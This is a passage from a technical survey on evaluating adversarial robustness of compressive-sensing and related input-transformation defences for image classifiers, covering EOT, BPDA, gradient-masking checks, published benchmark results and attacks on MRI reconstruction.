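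A gradient computed with one random mask covers only the coefficients that this mask kept, and the next mask will drop many of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with this through expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker maximises the average over the defence's random choices, and at each step averages the gradients from $k$ fresh draws:

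$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_e\, L\big(f(R_j(x+e))\big).$$

For a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, a short calculation gives the number of draws needed. Averaging $k$ masks weights each coefficient by the share of masks that kept it, and this unevenness wastes part of an $\ell_2$ budget. Against new masks, the attack achieves on average a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1-q}{qk}}}$$

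of the best possible effect. For $q=1/4$, that is 50% with one draw, 88% with ten and 93% with twenty. For $q=0.9$, a single draw already gives 95%. Real reconstructions are not linear, so an evaluator has to increase $k$ until the results stop changing. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws enough for a network that randomly switches off some of its units.

EOT fails if the draws are too few or do not represent the defence. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads pictures, an earlier attack used a fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew from the full distribution and reduced accuracy to zero. EOT also cannot repair wrong gradients, because averaging uninformative gradients does not make them more informative.

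### Differentiating through the solver

Iterative thresholding is a chain of simple operations. An attacker can "unroll" it, treating each iteration as one layer of a network, and let standard software differentiate the whole chain. Let $G$ be the derivative of the current estimate with respect to the measurements. Each iteration of soft thresholding updates it by

$$G \leftarrow D\left(G+\Theta^{\top}(I-\Theta G)\right),$$

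where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient that survives the threshold and a 0 for each one set to zero. The gradient therefore ignores coefficients below the threshold, even if a larger change would lift them above it. Hard thresholding has the same blind spot. With $K=1$ and coefficients $(6,-1,3)$, raising the 3 to 5 has no effect, but raising it to 7 replaces the 6 in the result. The gradient gives no hint of this.

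Many iterations can also make gradients vanish or explode, because each iteration multiplies the derivative by another factor. Peck and Goossens list this as a possible problem for their defence, which runs 26 to 64 iterations with standard classifiers. A sparse solver is less prone to this problem than some other defences, because every iteration uses the measurements.

For a single coefficient that stays above the threshold, with $\Theta=0.5$, each iteration multiplies the influence of earlier ones by $1-0.25=0.75$, so after 50 iterations the first iteration contributes less than a millionth. Later iterations still contribute, and the total derivative approaches 2, the correct value. If the picture entered only as the starting point, with the same factor of 0.75, the whole derivative would be below a millionth. The derivative can explode only if $\Theta$ stretches vectors so much that the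 solver fails to converge. This argument does not cover reconstruction by a trained network.

Memory is another common reason for avoiding exact gradients, since software normally stores every intermediate result. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a defence that runs for 1,500 iterations. Ordinary differentiation ran out of memory beyond 150. They instead used checkpointing, saving only the picture after each iteration, outside the graphics processor, and recomputing everything else when calculating the gradient. This kept the graphics processor's memory use constant but doubled the running time. For 64 iterations on a 224×224 colour picture, the saved states would take about 39 megabytes, or several times that if the transform has more coefficients than pixels. Memory is therefore hardly an obstacle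 to using exact gradients when evaluating a compressive sensing defence.

### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

When the reconstruction has no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute one. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the true reconstruction on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a simpler function on the backward pass. The simplest substitute is the identity, which assumes $R(x)\approx x$ and sets $J=I$. The attacker then reconstructs the perturbed picture, computes $g$ at the reconstruction, and applies it directly to the incoming pixels. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Attacks that also used the substitute on the forward pass were much weaker or completely ineffective, because they no longer used the defence's actual output.

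The identity works well when the defence changes the image little. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences on images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3% under BPDA.

BPDA with the identity in the backward pass works badly when the defence discards a lot. In the projection example, the identity gives the direction $(1,1,1,1)$ instead of $(1,0,0,0)$. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack is identical to the static one and shifts the score by 1 instead of 2. With a neural network, BPDA still gets some information from the reconstructed picture, but it wastes some of its perturbation budget on coefficients that the defence removes. Replacing the identity with the projection onto the currently kept coefficients avoids this.

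Despite this weakness, researchers long treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack on defences that clean the picture, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). Du and colleagues compared it with exact gradients on three such defences. Two use diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then remove it step by step. The third moves the picture towards more probable ones under a trained energy model. These are the robust accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 20 draws per step:

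| Defence | Identity BPDA with EOT | Exact gradients with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy model | 49.8 | 6.1 |

Exact gradients do not always give the strongest attack. *Keep It Real* reports that a classifier defended with Hyperprior, a learned compression model, kept 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet under exact gradients at 4/255. Identity BPDA reduced this to 10.9%, and BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression reduced it to 1.0%. For a more realistic compression model in the same study, the order was reversed, and exact gradients lowered accuracy the most. An evaluator therefore has to run several versions of the attack and, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, count the most successful one on each image.

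The attacker can also avoid differentiating the solver by searching only among pictures that the defence would return unchanged, a method Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. For a perfect sparse recovery, these are the sparse pictures $\Psi s$, and the attacker adjusts the few non-zero coefficients directly. This works only if such a picture lies within the perturbation budget. A real solver may alter the picture, since soft thresholding shrinks every coefficient, so the attacker must still test it on the full defence.

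### Checks that expose gradient masking

A failed attack may mean that the defence is robust or that the attack is poor. Several checks help to tell these apart, most of them from Athalye and colleagues. They rely on relations that must hold if each attack finds the worst perturbation available to it:

- Robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does. Peck and Goossens's attack through a substitute model left one defended network at about 37% for budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, so that attack made no use of the extra room.
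- With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero, since the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 128/255 already allows the attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which leaves the classifier at chance level.
- Accuracy should be no higher under a white-box attack than under a black-box one. An attacker with full knowledge can always run the black-box attack.
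- An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random perturbations.

*Keep It Real* also tests the gradient directly by replacing it with random numbers. For Hyperprior, at a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, accuracy was 77.8% with the real gradient and 76.6% with random numbers. The gradient through the compression model was evidently useless to the attacker, and the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

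Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although these signs do not cover every case. *Keep It Real* argues that if accuracy collapses at large budgets, the accuracy that remains at small ones is more likely to be genuine. However, its results show that a weak attack can produce the expected decline and still greatly overstate robustness. Under a ten-step attack, the accuracy of one compression model fell steadily from 46% at 2/255 to 14% at 16/255. Yet at 4/255 the ten-step attack left 36%, while 400 steps left 19%. An evaluator therefore also has to add steps until accuracy stops falling.

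### Recommendations for defences that transform the input

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences that run an iterative computation on each incoming picture, either to clean it or to adjust the network. All nine had reported too much robustness. Five of them used a network that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. Compressive sensing was not among the nine, but a sparse solver in front of a classifier belongs to the same category. Croce and colleagues recommend the following steps:

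1. Compute attacks on the bare classifier and on other models, and try them on the defended system. Use the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it failed to fool the model it came from. Some software returns the unaltered picture after a failure, which made one defence appear 61% accurate when the true figure was at most 52%. The bare network had 54%.
2. Run black-box attacks that use the class scores and others that use only the label, and check that the defended system withstands them better than the bare classifier does.
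3. Attack the full defence with exact gradients where possible, using several loss functions and random restarts.
4. If those gradients fail, try BPDA with different substitutes. One option averages the gradients at all the solver's intermediate pictures, which pushes each of them towards a wrong label. With this method, Croce and colleagues reduced one defence from a reported 51% to 3.7%.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random choices at each attack step.
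6. Design an attack for the particular defence. It should do more damage than attacks that ignore the defence; if it does not, the attack needs more work.

They also ask evaluators to weigh any gain against the extra computation, which made each picture take between 2 and 518 times as long in their study. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

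The newest guidance is on how to score a random defence. If a perturbed picture is misclassified in 10% of runs, an attack that takes 100 steps and stops at the first error will almost certainly count as a success, even though the defence usually classifies the picture correctly. Du and colleagues therefore save the final perturbed pictures and reclassify each one using the average output over many fresh reconstructions. With one reconstruction per picture, three trials on the same 60 pictures gave accuracies from 48% to 58%. With 50 reconstructions per picture, the range was 55% to 58%. When they rescored the attack from *DiffAttack* (2023) this way, accuracy under attack was 61.6%, compared with 46.9% in the original report.

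Averaging suits a system that can reconstruct each picture many times before it answers. If the system answers after one reconstruction and the attacker can resubmit the picture, a 10% failure rate may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker should know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues and Croce and colleagues let the attacker know only their distribution. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 45.8% for diffusion-based cleaning, and another of 16.8% from a test that controlled the randomness. If the defender draws a random mask after the picture arrives, the attacker cannot know it unless the random number generator is predictable. Testing with a known mask is still informative, because it shows how much of the protection comes from the reconstruction and how much from unpredictability.

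## What tests with adaptive attacks have found

Adaptive attacks have defeated several defences closely related to compressive sensing. These defences rebuild an image from randomly chosen pixels or from pieces of clean images. The main evidence on sparse reconstruction in a fixed basis comes from one set of ImageNet experiments, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. Tests of learned compression help in judging these results because they used many more attack steps against a similar pipeline.

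### Total variation, quilting and matrix completion

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) proposed several ways to process a picture before classification. One of them, total variation minimisation, drops a random set of pixels. It then looks for a picture $z$ that agrees with the received picture $x'$ on the remaining pixels and varies little between neighbours:

$$\min_z\ \|m\odot(z-x')\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i\sim j}|z_i-z_j|.$$

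The mask $m$ is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel dropped, and the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels. This is a form of compressive sensing in which the kept pixels are the measurements and the sparsity assumption is that most differences between neighbouring pixels in a photograph are close to zero.

Suppose an attacker adds 8 to the last pixel of the grey row $(2,2,2,2)$. If the mask drops that pixel, the method recovers the original row. If the mask keeps all four pixels and $\lambda=2$, the result is about $(2.33,\,2.33,\,2.33,\,9)$, and most of the corruption remains. If the attacker instead brightens the whole row to $(3,3,3,3)$, neighbouring pixels are still equal, so the method returns the brightened row whichever pixels it drops.

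Quilting replaces each small patch of the picture with a similar patch from a library of clean pictures. The result contains only clean pixels, but the attacker influences which patches the method picks. If the library contains the two patches $(2,2)$ and $(4,4)$, an incoming patch $(2.9,\,2.9)$ becomes $(2,2)$, while $(3.1,\,3.1)$ becomes $(4,4)$, so a change of 0.2 per pixel in the input changes the output by 2 per pixel.

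Quilting has no useful derivative because its output stays the same until a different patch is chosen. Total variation minimisation with random masks gives an attacker a different gradient on every run. Athalye and colleagues address the first problem with BPDA and the second with EOT, and they cite the denoising in this defence as a case where an attacker can use the identity in place of the derivative.

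The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network that labels 78% of clean photographs correctly. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Accuracy fell to 0% with a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one step in 255. This figure is for the whole defence, without the adversarial training (training on perturbed pictures) that its designers also proposed adding.

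The defence was one of nine from a single conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Plain adversarial training was one of the two that didn't, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255.

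JPEG compression was another of the transformations proposed in 2018. According to *Keep It Real*, Shin and Song had shown in a 2017 workshop paper that an attacker could bypass it entirely by making the compression differentiable.

*ME-Net* (2019) also drops random pixels, but it fills them in by assuming that the picture, viewed as a matrix of numbers, has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same pattern. If the first row is $(2,4)$ and the second is $(3,\,?)$, the missing entry must be 6. Low rank serves the same purpose as sparsity in compressive sensing and has the same weakness. If an attacker brightens the second row by 10%, it becomes $(3.3,\,6.6)$. The matrix still has rank one, so the low-rank assumption gives no basis for undoing the change.

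*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* included ME-Net among its targets. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* lists ME-Net and the 2018 transformations among the defences that suitably modified attacks have defeated.

These results matter for the undersampling design because the attacks on total variation and quilting require only that the reconstruction resemble the input image and that the average over random draws stabilise after a manageable number of draws. A sparse solver with a random Fourier mask meets both conditions. That doesn't prove that the same attack would reduce the design's accuracy to zero, but random measurement followed by optimisation is clearly not enough to stop an adaptive attacker.

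### A sparse encoder attacked by its designers

The neuro-inspired defence uses a learned dictionary, and its designers put considerable effort into attacking it. The encoder cuts a 32×32 picture from CIFAR-10 into 225 overlapping patches of 4×4 pixels. Each colour patch consists of 48 numbers, and the encoder computes its correlation with each of 500 dictionary elements. It keeps the 50 largest coefficients and drops each of these with probability 95%. It then sets the small remaining coefficients to zero and replaces each of the others with its sign times a fixed number for that dictionary element. On average, at most 2.5 of the 500 coefficients survive in each patch.

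The threshold depends on the perturbation budget. If the attacker can change a coefficient by at most 1, the encoder sets it to zero unless its absolute value is at least 3. The attacker can get a coefficient of 3.5 set to zero by lowering it to 2.5, or get a coefficient of 2.5 past the threshold by raising it, but can never turn a positive sign into a negative one. The attacker can't move coefficients with absolute values below 2 or above 4 across the threshold, but may still push one into or out of the top 50. Random dropping limits the effect of both kinds of change, because any given coefficient rarely reaches the decoder.

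A decoder network converts the signs into an array the size of the original picture, and a classifier labels the array. The designers trained the decoder and classifier together on clean pictures, so the array doesn't have to look like the original.

They attacked this system with projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255, averaging 40 random draws at each of 20 steps. The white-box attack differentiated through everything except the final thresholding and rounding to signs, for which it used BPDA. For the most successful attack, they trained a second decoder, this time to reproduce the picture, and computed the perturbation on that substitute system. Then they submitted the perturbed pictures to the real one. They also removed parts of the encoder one at a time and retrained the rest. Accuracies are in percent:

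| Encoder | No attack | White-box attack | Transfer from substitute decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.1 | 61.3 | 39.5 |
| Without threshold and signs | 81.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Without random dropping | 76.9 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Without selecting the top 50 | 65.7 | 23.4 | 30.0 |

The threshold and signs added almost 23 points of robust accuracy under the white-box attack but less than two under the transfer attack, so most of their apparent benefit was gradient masking. The masking was more extreme in the encoder without random dropping. The white-box attack had practically no effect on it, while the transfer attack cut its accuracy by more than half.

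Even without the substitute decoder, perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, without accounting for the encoder, reduced the complete system's accuracy to 57.8%. This was lower than the white-box result, which was already a warning sign.

The final 39.5% is slightly below the 42% to 46% accuracy of three adversarially trained networks that the designers tested for comparison. The attacks on those networks used 100 steps and 50 random restarts, while the attack on the encoder used 20 steps and one start, so a longer attack on the encoder might widen the gap. On Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, the encoder did better, with 65.5% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 53.3% and 59.5% for two adversarially trained networks under attacks with 20 steps and one start.

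The version with a decoder trained to reproduce the picture is closer to compressive sensing, whose output is also meant to look like the input. The designers attacked this version by treating the encoder and decoder together as the identity function when computing gradients, and its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 30.0%. The same attack hardly affected the main design (79.5%), because its decoder output is not a copy of the picture and the identity is a poor substitute for its derivative. An attacker can use the same simple approximation against a compressive sensing defence that reconstructs the picture faithfully.

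### The robust width defence on ImageNet

Peck and Goossens tested their defence on ImageNet with four ordinary pre-trained networks: two convolutional networks (WideResNet-101 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

The settings were chosen separately for each network by trying 1,000 combinations on 1,024 pictures. Combinations were judged by their accuracy on both clean pictures and pictures with static perturbations, which had a budget of 4/255. The chosen settings for WideResNet-101 and Swin-T used dual-tree complex wavelets, which distinguish directions in an image better than standard wavelets do. Those for the other two networks used shearlets, which are elongated ripples suited to representing edges. All four settings kept at least three quarters of the Fourier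 coefficients.

The white-box test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of automatic attacks, in the version for random defences. For the transfer test, Peck and Goossens computed perturbations on a substitute model with APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The Square attack is a black-box search that changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. The table includes two adversarially trained networks without the defence, a Swin Transformer and a ResNet-50. All budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

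| Network | No attack | White-box, 4/255 | Transfer, 8/255 | Transfer, 32/255 | Square, 8/255 | Square, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-101, defended | 70.5 | 53.5 ± 5.8 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| ResNet-50, defended | 70.6 | 30.7 ± 4.6 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 45.9 |
| Swin-T, defended | 66.1 | 43.4 ± 5.9 | 29.1 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16, defended | 56.8 | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 51.7 | 42.0 |
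| Swin, adversarially trained | 78.8 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.1 | 26.2 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 33.4 | 0.2 |

Taken at face value, these results are impressive for a method that needs no training. At 4/255 the defended WideResNet-101 comes within about six points of an adversarially trained Swin Transformer and beats DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model and kept 44.4%. The margins of error are wide. If they are 95% intervals, they imply that the white-box test used between 200 and 400 pictures per network, compared with about 1,000 in the other tests. They also account only for the choice of pictures, not for the possibility of a better attack.

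#### The white-box result

WideResNet-101 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same clean accuracy behind the defence, but their white-box results differ by 23 points. The transform may explain the gap better than the network does. The two networks with dual-tree wavelets kept 53.5% and 43.4%, while the two with shearlets kept 30.7% and 27.4%. In the transfer test at 8/255, where the attacker doesn't differentiate through the reconstruction, the ranking instead follows the type of network, with the two convolutional networks at the top, less than two points apart.

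This may be because dual-tree wavelets protect better against white-box attacks, or because the attack obtained worse gradients through them. Four networks are too few to tell which, especially as the settings differ in other ways and the tests use different budgets. An evaluator could find out by running both transforms with the same network and repeating the attack with BPDA, which Peck and Goossens do not report using.

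They also report no white-box test above 4/255, so the checks that depend on a growing budget are missing for the most relevant attack. A transfer test of the four networks at 4/255 would help too. WideResNet-101's accuracy under transfer attacks hardly changed as the budget fell from 32/255 to 8/255. If it were still below 53% at 4/255, an attack that ignored the reconstruction would have reduced accuracy more than one with full access to it, and the white-box accuracy would overstate the network's robustness.

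#### Why the flat transfer results need scrutiny

WideResNet-101 kept about 37% accuracy under the transfer attack at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. True robust accuracy should fall when the budget quadruples, since at 32/255 the attacker can change each pixel by about an eighth of its full range.

The results may be flat because the perturbations were optimised against a substitute network rather than the defended one. Once the attack thoroughly fools the substitute, further changes may exploit peculiarities that the defended network doesn't share. A transfer attack's success rate can therefore level off even without gradient masking. If that happened here, the flat results are weak evidence for or against robustness at large perturbation budgets.

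Sparse reconstruction alone is a less convincing explanation. With a threshold of 0.07, soft thresholding completely removes a perturbation coefficient of 0.06, but if the perturbation is made four times as large, the coefficient becomes 0.24 and is only reduced to 0.17. Scaling up the same perturbation should therefore let much more of it through. Either the larger perturbations had a different structure, or the networks were insensitive to what got through.

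It also seems unlikely that a software fault made the attack return many unaltered pictures. The adversarially trained networks scored 0.0% at 32/255, and they would have scored higher if a substantial share of the pictures they received had been clean.

Peck and Goossens do not report the accuracy of the four ordinary networks on the same pictures without the reconstruction. If the undefended WideResNet-101 also withstood the perturbations fairly well, the transfer attack was poorly suited to it. This could happen if the substitute, which they do not name, was adversarially trained, so that its perturbations fooled other adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones.

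#### The other checks for gradient masking

The transfer attack was far more effective than the Square attack, which queried the defended system directly. Peck and Goossens acknowledge that this could be a sign of gradient masking, since a direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. They attribute the difference to the transfer attack's use of APGD, which they consider much stronger than Square.

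The high accuracy at 32/255 in the Square test may also be due in large part to noise from the random masks. The Square attack compares the score of the correct class before and after each change. If a useful change lowers that score by 0.01 but the choice of mask shifts it by 0.1 between runs, the attack accepts or rejects changes almost at random. Averaging several runs for each comparison would reduce this problem but require more queries.

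Peck and Goossens also put their defence in front of four adversarially trained networks, because Croce and colleagues had found that some defences make robust networks worse. Under perturbations of 4/255, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 7.2 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.4 to 11.0 points. But the test was static, so it does not show whether the defence weakens these networks against an attacker who accounts for it.

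The white-box test is still the best evidence that sparse reconstruction by itself can withstand an adaptive attack. The theorem on robust width does not support that claim. The ResNet-50 results are at least consistent, since the white-box attack at 4/255 left lower accuracy than any of the other attacks did at larger budgets. This makes 30.7% a more credible estimate of robust accuracy than the 53.5% for WideResNet-101, though both figures are upper bounds.

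### Compression models that fill in plausible detail

*Keep It Real* examined why some learned compression models resist attack better than others. Most compression models aim for low distortion, meaning that the output should closely match the input pixel by pixel. When such a model discards the texture of leaves, it tends to produce a smooth green area. A model trained for realism generates a new leaf texture, which may differ more from the original pixels than the smooth area does but looks like part of a photograph.

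The study used CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable level of realism, so that the evaluators could change realism within a single model. They ran white-box attacks with 400 steps on a ResNet-50 and 5,000 ImageNet pictures. JPEG, for which they used a differentiable approximation, serves as a comparison:

| Defence | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
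| CRDR, low realism | 46.1 | 19.6 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0 | 36.9 | 19.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

Better clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage of high realism. At 4/255, the high setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low setting keeps only 17%. A comparison of two other models also suggests that realism helps. Under the strongest attack at 4/255, HiFiC, which is trained for realism, keeps 11.8% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for Hyperprior, which is trained for low distortion, even though HiFiC's clean accuracy is 17 points lower.

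The evaluators suggest two reasons: realistic output avoids artefacts that were absent from the classifier's training data, and the invented detail may hide what remains of the perturbation. They argue that gradient masking is not the cause, since the classifier's loss varied about as erratically around a picture at low realism as at high realism. At both settings, however, it varied about six times as much as for the bare classifier, so some masking may be present in both. Increasing the attack from 100 to 400 steps lowered the accuracy at high realism and 4/255 only from 20.8% to 19.2%, so this attack was close to its limit, though a different one might lower accuracy further.

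A classical sparse solver finds the smallest coefficients that fit the measurements. This favours smooth pictures without fine texture, and the solver cannot add detail of its own. Like the low-distortion models and JPEG, it therefore probably lacks the benefits of realism. Compressive sensing might gain them with a reconstruction network trained for realism.

The JPEG row is also a useful comparison for the results of Peck and Goossens, because JPEG's removal of small cosine coefficients is similar to thresholding in a wavelet or shearlet transform. With either method in front of a ResNet-50, clean accuracy is about 71%. At 4/255, accuracy falls to 0.3% with JPEG and 30.7% with the robust width defence. The networks may have different weights and the attacks differ, so the gap does not directly measure the difference between the defences. But the random mask and the repeated thresholding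 would have to make an enormous difference to account for it. The number of attack steps could explain part of the gap, because JPEG still had 8.7% accuracy after ten steps.

Some of the evaluators' other findings carry over more directly:

- White-box perturbations tended to follow the structure of the picture and concentrated on the edges of objects. Edges are where photographs have large wavelet coefficients, so this fits the argument that perturbations survive when they use basis elements the picture already uses.
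- Compressing and decompressing a picture several times had looked like a strong defence. When the evaluators attacked it with fewer cycles, accuracy dropped sharply, which means that the long chain of operations had mostly masked the gradients. A sparse solver is also a repeated operation. An evaluator could compute gradients through five iterations instead of 51 and test the resulting perturbation on the full solver.
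- Placing the realistic version of CRDR in front of robust networks lowered their accuracy in every case. The evaluators tried eleven of the top models from RobustBench, a public ranking. This is the opposite of what Peck and Goossens found with static perturbations.

### Perturbations added after compression

The attacks described so far alter the picture before the defence processes it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse order, in which an image is compressed first and the attacker then perturbs the result. If $C$ is the compression, the classifier receives $C(x)+\eta$ instead of $C(x+e)$. For compressive sensing, this corresponds to an attacker who alters the reconstructed image before it reaches the classifier.

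They argue that compression makes the classifier easier to fool by bringing the boundaries between classes closer to the picture. The effect is smaller than their headline comparison suggests. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the text sets 23.4% accuracy under the one-step gradient attack against 8.5% when JPEG compression comes first. But a breakdown by budget in the same paper lists the 8.5% at a budget of 0.06, where the attack without compression leaves 10.0%:

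| Budget | One-step attack | JPEG, then one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

At equal attack budgets, compression lowers accuracy under attack by one to four points. The gap shrinks as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues describe it as growing. The differences are larger on ImageNet, but the listed default settings give attacks on compressed pictures about twice the budget and, for projected gradient descent, twice as many steps. In one CIFAR-100 result, JPEG compression instead raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 0.01% to 4.7%.

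They also applied JPEG compression after the one-step attack, as a defence would, and the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. The attack did not take the compression into account, so this is another success for JPEG against a non-adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks reduce accuracy with JPEG to almost zero.

The part of the study most relevant to compressive sensing tested how compression affects a classifier's tolerance of changes to a picture. Evans and colleagues took 100 correctly classified pictures and shifted each one in small steacross a two-dimensional plane. One direction of the plane was the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the other was random. They then compressed every shifted picture, as a defence would compress an attacked one, and recorded whether the classifier still gave the right label. Stronger compression lowered both the share of correct labels and the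 average margin, which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Losing detail therefore made the classifier less tolerant of changes on average, even though compression removed some of each change.

Their theoretical argument does not establish the same conclusion. They assume that a change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the picture moves the class scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and infer that the classifier can withstand changes of at most $m/L$, where $m$ is the margin. But the assumption implies that $m/L$ is the minimum change needed to reach the boundary, not the maximum. If the margin is 6 and $L$ is 2, the attacker needs a change of at least 3 and possibly much more. A smaller margin therefore lowers the guaranteed minimum but does not show that the classifier is easier to fool.

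A sparse reconstruction that discards more of the image, through stronger undersampling or a higher threshold, removes more of the perturbation. It also removes more of the detail that separates the correct class from other classes, which shrinks the classifier's margin. An adaptive attacker concentrates on changes that survive the reconstruction, so the filtering removes less of the attack, but the margin is still smaller. The reconstruction can therefore make attacks easier, as Cheng and colleagues found for ISTA-Net at the small budget, where an attacker with access to the model succeeded more often than against the bare classifier.

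## Attacks aimed at the reconstruction itself

The attacks in the previous sections aim at the label. An attacker can also aim at the reconstructed picture and look for a small perturbation $e$ that makes

$$\|R(x+e)-R(x)\|_2$$

as large as possible. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in medical imaging. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures Fourier coefficients. Skipping many of them shortens the scan, and an algorithm then has to compute the picture from the rest, as in the undersampling defence.

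Much of the mathematics carries over to pictures sent to a classifier. When the measurement matrix has orthonormal rows, as an undersampled Fourier transform does, every change to the measurements corresponds to a change to the picture of the same $\ell_2$ length. Success is judged differently, because a badly reconstructed picture may still get the right label. Scanners also have no attacker, but Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, study the worst case because faulty coils or a moving patient can disturb the measurements.

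### Whether learned reconstruction is less stable than sparse recovery

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or computerised tomography (CT) scans. The preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019), describes how they searched for harmful perturbations. Starting from random values, they used gradient ascent to increase

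$$\tfrac12\|R(x+e)-x\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|e\|_2^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the perturbation smaller. In some runs they replaced $x$ in the first term with the undisturbed reconstruction. They also added letters and playing-card symbols to the scans, to see whether small details survived, and changed the number of measurements:

| Network | Scans | Share measured | Tiny perturbation | Small added details | More measurements |
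|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI | 60% | severe damage | kept | not possible |
| Deep MRI | heart MRI | 33% | severe damage | kept | better |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI | 15% | severe damage | partly lost | no improvement |
| Med 50 | medical CT | 50 lines | moderate damage | – | worse |
| Ell 50 | CT of ellipses | 50 lines | – | lost | worse |
| DAGAN | brain MRI | 20% | – | blurred | worse |

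The main text of the paper by Antun and colleagues shows the damage in pictures and gives no error values. The smallest perturbation of Deep MRI was invisible to the eye, but it produced false structures in the reconstruction that a doctor could mistake for real ones. These structures remained when they added random noise with a quarter of the perturbation's norm. Harmful perturbations therefore fill a region around the one the search found, so an attacker does not need to match it exactly.

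The same perturbations had no visible effect on a sparse recovery method that combined shearlets with a form of total variation. Antun and colleagues concluded that learned reconstruction is typically unstable, while stable methods exist for the same task. But their test of sparse recovery was what work on classifiers would call static, because they computed every perturbation for a network and then passed it to the sparse method.

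Darestani and colleagues computed separate perturbations for each of four reconstruction methods. Two were trained networks, a U-net as a simple baseline and VarNet, the best network on their dataset at the time. The third, ConvDecoder, is a network that needs no training data because it starts from random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of a single scan. The fourth was $\ell_1$ minimisation with wavelets. They tested the methods on ten knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements, using perturbations of up to 8% of the measurements' $\ell_2$ norm.

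Attacking $\ell_1$ minimisation took some care, because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem. Instead of differentiating through the solver, Darestani and colleagues adjusted the picture $z$ and the perturbation $e$ of the measurements together, so as to reduce

$$\tfrac12\|\Phi z-(\Phi x+e)\|_2^2+\lambda\|Hz\|_1-\beta\|z-x\|_2^2 .$$

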